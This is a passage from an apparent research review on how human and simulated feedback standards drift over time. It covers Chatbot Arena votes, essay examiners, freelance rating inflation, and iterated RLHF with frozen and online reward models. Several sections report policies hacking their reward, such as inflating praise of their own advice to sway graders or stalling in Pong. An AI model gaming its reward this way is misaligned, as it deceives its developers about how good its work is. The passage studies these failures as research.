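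These tests make it likely that visitors did become harder to please. The rate is less certain, with estimates ranging from about 1 to 2.6 points a month depending on the method.

### Returning visitors and newcomers

The rise could still have come from a change in who was voting, so Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month. Compared with their own earlier votes, these voters rejected both answers 1.90 points more often each month. A stricter test compared votes by the same identifier on the same pair of models, cast more than a month apart. There the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68, based on only 11,642 votes.

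Newcomers also became harsher. In an analysis of only each identifier's first recorded vote, voters who arrived one month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to do so than newcomers in May 2023. They could not have become stricter through earlier votes on the site, so Chen and colleagues suggest that they brought higher expectations from using AI elsewhere. If the same happens in offices, replacing a supervisor who has become stricter would not restore her earlier standard, because her successor would also arrive with higher expectations.

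Practice on the site seems to explain part of the change among returning voters. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than people who had voted less. After the researchers allowed for the number of earlier votes, the monthly rise among returning voters fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points.

These comparisons are less reliable because the identifiers come from network addresses. Several people in one office can share an address, and one person can vote from both home and work. Some apparent newcomers may therefore be experienced voters on a different network, and some apparent changes in one voter may be differences between colleagues.

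The change was gradual and did not come from the contrast between one answer and the next. Because the site chose which models people saw, the researchers could test whether seeing a strong model made a voter harsher on the next pair. When the better model in the previous vote was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of rejecting both answers fell by 0.11 points, which is not significantly different from zero. When the researchers compared each voter only with their own other votes, it fell by 0.25 points, which is significant but in the opposite direction to a contrast effect. The test covers only people who stayed to vote again, so it misses anyone who left in disappointment after seeing a strong model.

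### A steady ranking under a rising bar

As visitors rejected more pairs, they chose a winner less often, and the share of ties stayed about the same. When they chose a winner, they preferred the stronger model about two thirds of the time. During 2024, the estimated trend in the stronger model's share of these choices was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the 7.4 months of data from that year, this share could have moved by at most about 2 points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

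The theory of comparative judgment described earlier predicts this result. It is also evidence against the simpler explanation that visitors had become tired or careless, since careless voters would have picked the stronger model less often. Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model from the same votes they were testing, which could have made the ranking look steadier than it was. When they took the ratings from alternate weeks and tested them on the weeks in between, the trend for 2024 was still only 0.01 points a month.

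The ranking was less steady in 2023. In the first few months, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level. It then recovered somewhat and, from December onwards, stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes from about nine of the fifteen months.

An average over thousands of pairs can also hide changes in what people value. If visitors came to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model would win more often when its answer was the shorter one and less often when its answer was the longer one, and the two changes could cancel out.

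### Correcting one model's record with votes on others

Chatbot Arena kept old models in circulation, which gave the researchers a large set of frozen references. They used it to test whether votes on some models could correct votes on others. For each of 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, Chen and colleagues did the following:

- They estimated how much the rejection rate had changed each month on all the pairs that did not include that model.
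- They subtracted those monthly changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.
- They measured the trend that was left.

Suppose visitors rejected both answers in 12 per cent of a model's pairings in January and 20 per cent in July. If the rejection rate for pairings of other models rose by 7 points over the same months, only 1 point of this model's 8-point rise needs an explanation specific to the model.

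Before the correction, rejection rates rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. A developer tracking those models one at a time would have concluded that almost all were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The correction worked on votes that the researchers had not used to estimate it, so its success was not guaranteed. That success shows that the change was common to nearly all the models, which matters for anyone who wants to correct a record, but it doesn't show that a rising standard caused the change. If visitors had started asking questions that were harder for every model, rejections would have risen for all of them and the correction would have removed the trend just as well. The evidence against that explanation comes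 from the tests of prompts.

A developer could test a supervisor's saved memos the same way, by checking whether the average shift in her marks on some of them corrects her marks on the others. But the researchers based their monthly figures on hundreds of thousands of votes. With one supervisor and a few dozen saved memos, a monthly correction could add more noise than it removes.

### Better models or the passing of time

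Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that people grew used to better AI, as adaptation-level theory would suggest. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, with a correlation of 0.99 with the date. The researchers estimate that rejections of a fixed pair rose by 7.32 points for every 100 points the average model gained. It gained 245 points over the period, which implies a rise of 17.9 points in rejections, close to the 17.8 they measured by date. Anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well, including frustration with AI or familiarity with its typical mistakes.

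The arrival dates of new models did not clearly separate these causes. Visitors should become stricter after a leap in model quality, but rejections of fixed pairs rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived and fell by 1.3 points when an updated GPT-4 Turbo became the top model. The date a model first appeared on the site is also a poor measure of when visitors got used to it.

The votes alone cannot distinguish higher standards from closer reading, so Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers with known flaws. They also propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI before rating the same saved answers. Without such an experiment, the cause of the rise remains unknown.

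Arena's visitors volunteered to compare chatbots, and most of their conversations were a single question and answer. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards kept rising as models improved further. The study is also a recent preprint, and its estimate is unsuitable as a correction factor for memos.

### How strictly examiners mark essays over time

Essay marking is closer to a supervisor's work because examiners read long pieces of writing, give marks instead of picking winners, and may return to the same job year after year. Examination bodies have a practical reason to measure drift, since a pupil should not lose marks because an examiner reached her essay late in the season.

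Researchers usually measure changes in examiners' severity against reference marks. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked*, a University of Bristol report, used data from England's national English writing tests in summer 2008. An expert panel had set "true" marks for certain essays, and the report examined whether the gap between those marks and the examiners' marks changed over the marking period. If an examiner averages 1 mark above the panel in the first week and 1 mark below it in the last, she has become 2 marks stricter.

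The sign of the gap matters. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* defines accuracy by the absolute difference between marks, which ignores whether the examiner marked too high or too low. The examiner in the example would be off by 1 mark in both weeks, so her accuracy would look constant. A developer who monitors a supervisor by how often she disagrees with an expert could miss a change of standard in the same way.

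Experience does not seem to keep examiners' judgments from changing. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new examiners, experienced examiners and team leaders were about equally accurate on an English essay, and that their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. Within these groups, individual examiners' accuracy varied significantly from one time to another. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, a study of the writing paper in a national exam between 2002 and 2014, found that individual examiners' strictness and consistency were not stable either. An examiner's record from one year was a weak guide to the next, and turnover in the group made it even less useful.

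Individual examiners can drift without shifting the group's average. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of a group of essay examiners in five successive periods. The examiners drifted towards the group's mean, so the strict ones became milder and the lenient ones stricter. These opposite movements can leave a pupil's expected mark unchanged if examiners are assigned at random, but a lone supervisor has no colleagues whose drift could offset hers.

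The available figure for the average shift is small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a test-scoring company's summary of its research, reports that maths marking was fairly stable and that marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay markers became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. Together, these shifts changed a pupil's final result by less than 1 point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in reporting stable marks, and a final result combines many answers, so the marks for a single essay may have shifted by more than this figure suggests. The mixed changes in essay marking also resemble a change in priorities, which a supervisor's overall mark could hide.

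The controls that examination bodies impose may partly explain the contrast with Chatbot Arena, where visitors have no marking scheme and nobody checks their votes. Organisations that run important exams monitor examiners' accuracy, and according to *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects*, they may change pupils' marks or retrain or dismiss the examiner if accuracy is poor. Hoskens and Wilson describe a quicker control, in which table leaders received estimates of drift during marking and passed the feedback on to their examiners.

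Pupils' essays also probably improve much more slowly from year to year than chatbots did in 2023 and 2024. If so, examiners had less reason to raise their standards, and the small average shift does not show that marking schemes and monitoring would keep standards steady when reviewers judge a rapidly improving agent.

Examination researchers have used saved work much as described earlier for memos. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* compared two consecutive years of reading and writing results from a statewide test, with samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 pupils. Two examiners marked each pupil's writing from 0 to 5. Before putting the two years' results on one scale, the researchers had the first year's test scored again, so that a change in examiners' severity would not look like a change in pupils' ability.

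Order effects remain a concern in marking too. *Research into marking quality* (2009), by QCA, the body then responsible for England's national curriculum tests, lists contrast with the preceding essays among the main sources of bias. The report could not measure this effect because examiners marked on paper. The lack of a contrast effect in Arena is reassuring, but Arena's answers are short and on unrelated topics, whereas an examiner reads one essay after another on the same question.

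### Ratings that rose on a freelance marketplace

Employers on a large online marketplace for freelance work became more lenient over time. They hire people for jobs such as programming and data entry, and rate them from 1 to 5 stars when the contract ends. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found in *Reputation Inflation* that the average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces.

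Freelancers might simply have improved, so the researchers used employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a program on early comments to predict each comment's star rating, then applied it to later comments. This keeps the early relationship between words and stars fixed, much as a reward model trained in January preserves the judgments made that month.

By early 2016, ratings had risen from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the comments. The comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and Filippas and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.61, or about 68 per cent, to lower standards. The same words also came with higher scores over time. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

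The 68 per cent figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise to lower standards. The abstract of the version published in *Marketing Science*, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), gives no percentage and attributes "much of the observed increase" to lower standards. All these estimates are too low if employers' praise also became more generous over the years, and too high if employers became more reserved in writing while remaining just as satisfied.

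The marketplace also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15 per cent privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4 per cent publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent publicly gave at least four stars. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose. Filippas and colleagues conclude that satisfaction was falling and public standards were falling faster. They report checks to rule out a tightening of private standards, which would have made these employers resemble Arena's visitors.

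### What pushes a standard up or down

Filippas and colleagues explain the leniency by the cost of giving a bad score. In their model, an employer who received bad work still gives a good score if

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δw is the income the freelancer loses because of a bad score, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels, whether from sympathy or fear of complaints. An employer with a high c will lie even if everyone else is honest.

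The loss Δw depends on what other employers do. In one of the paper's examples, half of the freelancers succeed at 80 per cent of jobs and the other half at 20 per cent. If all employers are honest, a bad score costs a freelancer 0.36 of the value of a successful job. If nearly all of them lie, good scores convey little and the loss falls to 0.18. Employers therefore have less reason to lie as more of them do so, which explains why ratings rise quickly at first and then level off. This does not explain the spiral that Filippas and colleagues also describe, in which a given number of stars becomes more damaging as higher scores become normal, because that spiral requires a scale with several levels and their basic model has only two scores.

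A policy change let the researchers test whether employers scored freelancers differently when the scores had consequences. In March 2015 the marketplace began to publish freelancers' average private scores, updating them only after five new ratings so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores then rose by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale relative to what the written comments predicted. The increase was small, but it began as soon as the averages were published. Because freelancers could not easily identify the employer behind a score, the researchers think employers were trying to avoid harming freelancers more than they were trying to avoid retaliation. They acknowledge that freelancers may also have started telling employers how much the score mattered.

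Arena's visitors had no such reason for leniency. They didn't know which company's model they were rejecting, and voting against it had no consequences for them, while better models kept raising their expectations. Product reviews partly fit this account. Reviewers rarely worry about hurting a product, and Filippas and colleagues note that average scores on such sites are lower and sometimes fall over time. But researchers have usually attributed that fall to changes in who writes the reviews, so it is weaker evidence than votes by the same people.

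A community's habits can also affect reviewers' standards. *Inflation in Reputation Systems*, an exploratory study of one review platform, found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings before they had picked up the platform's habits. On Arena, by contrast, experience was associated with harsher votes. Time spent reviewing therefore has no fixed effect on standards. The effect probably depends on what other reviewers do and on the consequences of giving a low mark.

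A supervisor who marks an agent's memos seems closer to an Arena visitor than to an employer rating a freelancer, because her low marks don't cost a freelancer income. She may still have reasons to be lenient. Approving a mediocre memo saves her time if every rejection means another draft to read or an explanation to write, and low marks may embarrass her colleagues if they built the agent. To check for such leniency, a developer could ask her for a second, private mark on a sample of memos, keep it out of training and hidden from her colleagues, and see whether the gap between the two marks grows over the months.

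## Simulated training rounds with a judge that never changes

To keep the judge fixed, researchers replace the reviewers with a large reward model called the *gold* model. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, and a smaller reward model, the *proxy*, learns from those labels. Researchers then train the policy to raise the proxy's score. The gold model can also easily score the policy's outputs at every stage of training, so the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score measures the overoptimisation.

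### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton developed this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels.

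The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If α is 0.33 and β is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is about 100. If training continues to a KL of about 735, the answers are no better than they were at the start.

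The curve has a different shape for best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000. Picking the best of 60,000 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 10. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for a similar gain, so a developer who monitors KL for signs of overoptimisation needs a separate threshold for each training method.

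Larger proxies and more labels both made the fall less steep. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped, but training four times on the same labels didn't. A KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would have, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a new law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. In their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of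 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

These curves describe a single round. Gao and colleagues also used theirs to predict the effect of several. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

gold score = d × (α − β log d) + β × d × log k

With the values above, one round to a distance of 20 goes well past the peak and ends at a gold score of 0.6. Splitting that distance into four rounds of 5 raises the final score to 3.4. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.4, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

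The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for very short rounds. New rounds also don't recover what the policy loses through α, a loss the researchers link to selecting answers that the proxy overrates by chance.

### Four rounds against one gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of training with prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for research on simulated feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. A new proxy learned from the choices, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps with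 a very small KL penalty. The researchers ran nearly every version with eight random seeds and scored the results on 2,000 held-out instructions.

A developer who repeats the rounds has to make three choices, and the researchers compared several options for each.

| Choice | Options | Outcome by round four |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training the proxy | Newest round only; equal sample from every round; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best |
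| Reward model for scoring answers | Newest; average score of all; lowest score from any; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; averaging scores and taking the lowest gained most at 160 million |
| Starting point for the policy | Initial policy; last round's policy; a blend of the last round's start and end | The initial policy did best |

After a single round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL under all three ways of choosing labels, if the policy restarted from its initial version. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

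This flattening resembles the logarithmic curve that Gao and colleagues predicted, in which the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second. But their prediction depends on distances adding up across rounds, which didn't happen in the best runs because they restarted the policy each time.

Average scores don't show all of the remaining disagreement between the proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues put both sets of scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

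Pooling all the labels worked best, probably mostly because it gave the proxy more data. By round four, the pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. About three quarters of the equal sample's comparisons came from earlier rounds, and it did slightly better than the newest 1,000, so the old labels were about as useful as the new ones. Pooling's advantage might be smaller for a developer with plenty of labels in each round, since 1,000 is below the level at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn much.

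Restarting each round from the initial policy, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic, was the safest choice. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had become less varied, so the later reward models could do little to improve it. Runs that sampled labels the same way but restarted the policy improved every round.

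Blending set the new starting point at

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × trained policy

with the calculation applied to the models' parameters. It improved steadily on average, and more with the larger reward model, but it couldn't rescue runs that had already overoptimised badly. Correcting the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily correct a policy that learned from the faulty one. Restarting avoids this problem, though it discards useful progress along with the faults and limits how far training can go.

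Four rounds are too few to show whether the process would eventually settle. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider a reward model that is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on outputs from the policy trained with it would give the same model again. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. Policy training generally breaks that condition, because a small change in scores can make a very different answer score highest.

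The models were also tiny by current standards. Wolf and colleagues chose the policy's size to limit computing time, which was about 35 hours per four-round run. They cite Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy had much the same overoptimisation curve, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, in a single round.

### Reward models that suit only one policy

If the policy restarts each round, the reward model must be able to guide it all the way from poor outputs to good ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that reward models often can't do this. They trained a reward model and a policy together, as usual, on simulated control tasks where a known reward function supplied the labels. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new policy from a random start, and scored that policy with the known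 reward function.

In a task where a simulated robot learns to run, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained between batches of labels, while keeping the number of labels the same. More training made the first policy better and the new one worse. With the longest training, most of the labelled clips showed good running, so McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model was trained on too few comparisons between bad and mediocre movement to guide a policy that was just starting to learn. Similarly, a reward model fitted only to July's polished memos might be a poor guide for an agent that still writes like January's. Pooling may also have helped Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies by keeping comparisons of early, weaker answers in the data.

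A second task showed that the first policy's performance may not reveal the problem. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so it rarely visited the other, and the labels contained little information about that room. Some reward models gave very high scores to places there. The first policy performed about the same whether the researchers used a single reward model or averaged five. But when they trained new policies with the single model, the results were erratic, and many policies ended with almost no true reward. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

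These are simple environments, and longer training of the first policy did not noticeably worsen the problem in the small grid tasks. A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), repeated the test with reward functions that its method had corrected during training. New policies trained on these reward functions generally did well. Longer training improved the result in a pandemic simulation, but much longer training worsened it in a glucose-monitoring simulation. The study recommends training a new policy for as many steps as it took to correct the reward function. A reward model that works for one length of training may therefore fail if the next round runs longer.

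### Small batches of new labels

Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 new labels at a time. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used smaller, more frequent batches to try to keep a reward model accurate. The reward model labels many pairs of the policy's current outputs. At intervals, the gold judge labels a small selection, usually the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. The policy trains on both kinds of labels with DPO, while the reward model trains only on the gold judge's.

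In four of the tasks, the gold judge was a formula or program, such as one that counted the different nouns in a short text. These tasks began with 1,600 labels and added 1,000 to 4,000 more during training. For chat answers, the labels came from GPT-4 or from Eurus, an existing reward model.

Singhal and colleagues directly measured how a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes. They trained one on 50,000 labels of the initial policy's outputs, froze it, and checked how often it agreed with the gold judge about the current policy's outputs. Its accuracy fell on most of the programmed tasks, at times to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. The updated reward model learned from far fewer labels, but its accuracy held steady or improved. Because the judge never changed, the frozen model's loss of accuracy came entirely from the change in outputs.

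On one task, Singhal and colleagues report that their method needed 100 new labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy trained on gold labels alone. The advantage was unclear for maths expressions. For chat answers, the method earned more reward from its own gold judge but had no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark of chat quality. They think their gold judges and the benchmark reward different things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of the gold-model method, which measures only how far the proxy departs from the labels. It misses cases where the labels themselves depart from what people want, for instance when a reviewer chooses an answer that only looks right.

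Using the policy as its own judge was less reliable than keeping a separate reward model. It failed on two of the programmed tasks and did poorly on a third, although it did best on the fourth. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the policy's noisy labels damaged its ability to judge. Ding and colleagues raise the broader concern that AI feedback relies on the labelling model already agreeing with the intended goal.

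Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used larger models at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback played the reviewer. It chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its choices were noisy but its preferences never changed. The researchers compared four schedules:

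- collect all the labels on the starting policy's answers, then train once;
- collect 25,600 labels at a time, then retrain both models on everything gathered so far;
- adjust both models after every 64 labels;
- do the same, but also use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare.

The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result the first one reached with 200,000. The claim in the abstract that a million labels should match a billion is an extrapolation.

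Even with frequent updates, earlier versions of the third schedule improved for a while and then collapsed. In those versions, the training signal for each answer was its predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal. Their win rates come from the same simulated reviewer that supplied the labels, so they measure how efficiently the method learns that reviewer's preferences, not how much people would like the answers.

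### Rubrics and penalties that change during training

Some recent experiments change the criteria as well. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. People wrote the original rubrics, averaging about 10 criteria for everyday prompts and 18 for science and maths problems. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. If it found a difference that the rubric didn't cover, it could write a new criterion. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the answers.

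The original rubrics mostly described what a good answer should contain, so they did not cover some faults that appeared only during training. For example, policies in earlier work learned to call their own advice highly relevant, which often led the grading model to overrate it. Adding criteria for such faults resembles what EvalGen's users did when they saw a new kind of bad output.

Policies trained with the growing rubrics scored up to 8 per cent higher than those trained with the fixed ones. The test included prompts graded only by the original human criteria, so easier criteria can't explain the whole gain. The changing standard also did little harm to training, because the algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt at the same step. A new criterion that every answer fails therefore has no effect on that comparison.

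Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the training direction is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to a true set of things that matter, so it would not cover a criterion that o3-mini invented and no user cared about.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a method that trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. It reports gains from doing so, and the rubrics seemed to become more concrete. It compares the method with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance, with a fixed reward model, and with other ways of updating both the policy and the rubric writer. One of these alternates between 50 steps of training the policy and 50 steps of training the rubric writer.

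Retraining the reward model does not always help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied clinical counselling and creative writing, where certain rewarded patterns spread to most of the policy's answers during training against a fixed reward model. The researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found, but the policy still exploited it. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 78.5 and 78.6 per cent, so test accuracy gave little indication of whether the policy would exploit a reward model during training.

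Their own method keeps the same reward model and subtracts penalties from its scores, updating the penalties as new patterns appear. It allowed longer training and produced better answers. However, it can only penalise faults that already appear in the outputs, and the researchers tested each policy on only one kind of task.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until the policy exploits the evaluator in ways that are harder to detect. It also cites an experiment in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed, and concludes that training still needs human preference data.

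### When old labels contradict new ones

Gao, Wolf, Singhal, Asghari and their colleagues used gold judges whose preferences stayed the same throughout training, so their simulations can't show whether pooling old labels would still work if the judge changed between rounds. Son and colleagues did switch judges, but only in fixed datasets, so the policy never wrote new answers for the new judge.

To test both changes together, researchers could repeat Wolf and colleagues' experiment but switch to a different gold model after the second round. Pooling should still do best if the new judge were only stricter, but the newest-only option could do better if the new judge rewarded different qualities.

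How fast a judge's preference must change before pooling old labels with new ones makes the estimate worse depends on the number of labels. Suppose a supervisor compares long and short memos 100 times in each of four rounds, and her preference moves steadily towards short ones. The newest round alone estimates the gap between the two kinds with a standard error of about 0.2. Pooling all four rounds halves that error, but the pooled estimate lags a round and a half behind her current preference. If the two kinds are nearly evenly matched, pooling gives the better estimate as long as short memos' share of wins rises by less than about 3 percentage points a round. With 1,000 comparisons a round, the limit falls to about 0.9 points, because the newest labels already give a precise estimate and the old ones mainly add bias.

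## Training experiments with live human raters

In ordinary training, people judge each new version of the policy, so its outputs and their standards can change together. Four projects published between 2017 and 2022 tested this kind of training and helped make it common practice. OpenAI ran three of them, the earliest jointly with DeepMind, and Anthropic ran the fourth. They give good evidence that judgments of current outputs improve a policy, but only one checked for a change in the reviewers, and it did so loosely.

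### Feedback at the start or throughout training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy continued to train, and the next clips came from the current policy.

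Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting agents did badly. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same moves in endless rallies. The researchers explain that a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true goal, and an agent that maximises that part can behave bizarrely. They conclude that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

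However, a program supplied the labels for this comparison by choosing whichever clip earned more of the task's true reward. The program's standard could not drift, so the failure must have come from the change in the agents' behaviour. Singhal and colleagues confirmed this explanation in 2024, when they found that a frozen reward model often became less accurate as the policy changed.

Most agents learned about as well from human labels as from the program's labels, or slightly less well. On most of the Atari games, human labels often gave results similar to those from 40 per cent fewer program labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, or the contractors' uneven pace may explain the difference. A contractor who works in bursts gives the reward model many labels on one version of the policy and few on the next.

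Christiano and colleagues planned to collect labels quickly at first and then more slowly. In the Atari games, the rate halved after 5 million frames of play and fell to about a tenth after 50 million. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 of about 5,500 labels, a sliding window of the kind described earlier, so that new labels kept enough weight. They chose this window because the agent's behaviour changes, but it would also discard judgments that reflect an outdated standard. They assumed a constant 10 per cent chance that a reviewer answers at random, which would be wrong if the contractors became tired or more skilled.

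Agents trained with continued human feedback can still hack their reward, which means earning a high score without doing what people wanted. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined human comparisons with expert demonstrations. Their agents beat ones that only imitated the experts in seven of nine games, but the researchers found some reward hacking.

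### Summaries needed fresh labels but simple styles did not

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks: continuing a book passage in a positive style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. Reviewers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs.

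For online collection, the researchers fixed a schedule in advance. An episode is one piece of writing by the policy, and training lasted 2 million episodes. With N₀ labels at the start and N by the end,

labels due by episode n = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Half of the labels after the initial set were due in the first 29 per cent of training and three quarters in the first half. Training paused if the reviewers fell behind. The researchers trained the reward model before policy training began and retrained it 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels, so about half of the retrainings also fell in the first 29 per cent of training. Each retraining started from scratch and used all the labels collected so far. The schedule suits a policy that changes fastest at the beginning, but it does not adjust to how much the policy has changed.

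The researchers compared policies trained this way with policies whose reward model learned only from the original model's outputs.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Share of comparisons won by online collection |
|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for the Reddit posts and does not explain the difference.

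Each figure comes from 1,024 passages, articles or posts, so the sampling error is only about 1.5 points. Random variation between training runs matters more. On the Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 online labels won only 40 per cent of comparisons with one trained on 30,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so this variation can probably move a result by 10 points. The advantage of online collection is only slightly larger than that, although it appeared on both summary tasks. Ziegler and colleagues also found an advantage on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human summary, but warned that it might be largely noise for the news articles.

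The researchers suggest that the styles did not need fresh labels because they need so few labels overall. Policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels of the original model's outputs did about equally well. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 10 for the positive style and 6 for the descriptive one, which limited how far the outputs could move from those the reviewers had judged. By analogy, one batch of labels might be enough to teach an agent the right tone for a memo, but choosing what to include would need continued review.

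Online collection also led the summarising policies to mostly copy, which the researchers had not intended. The policies took whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Reviewers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles.

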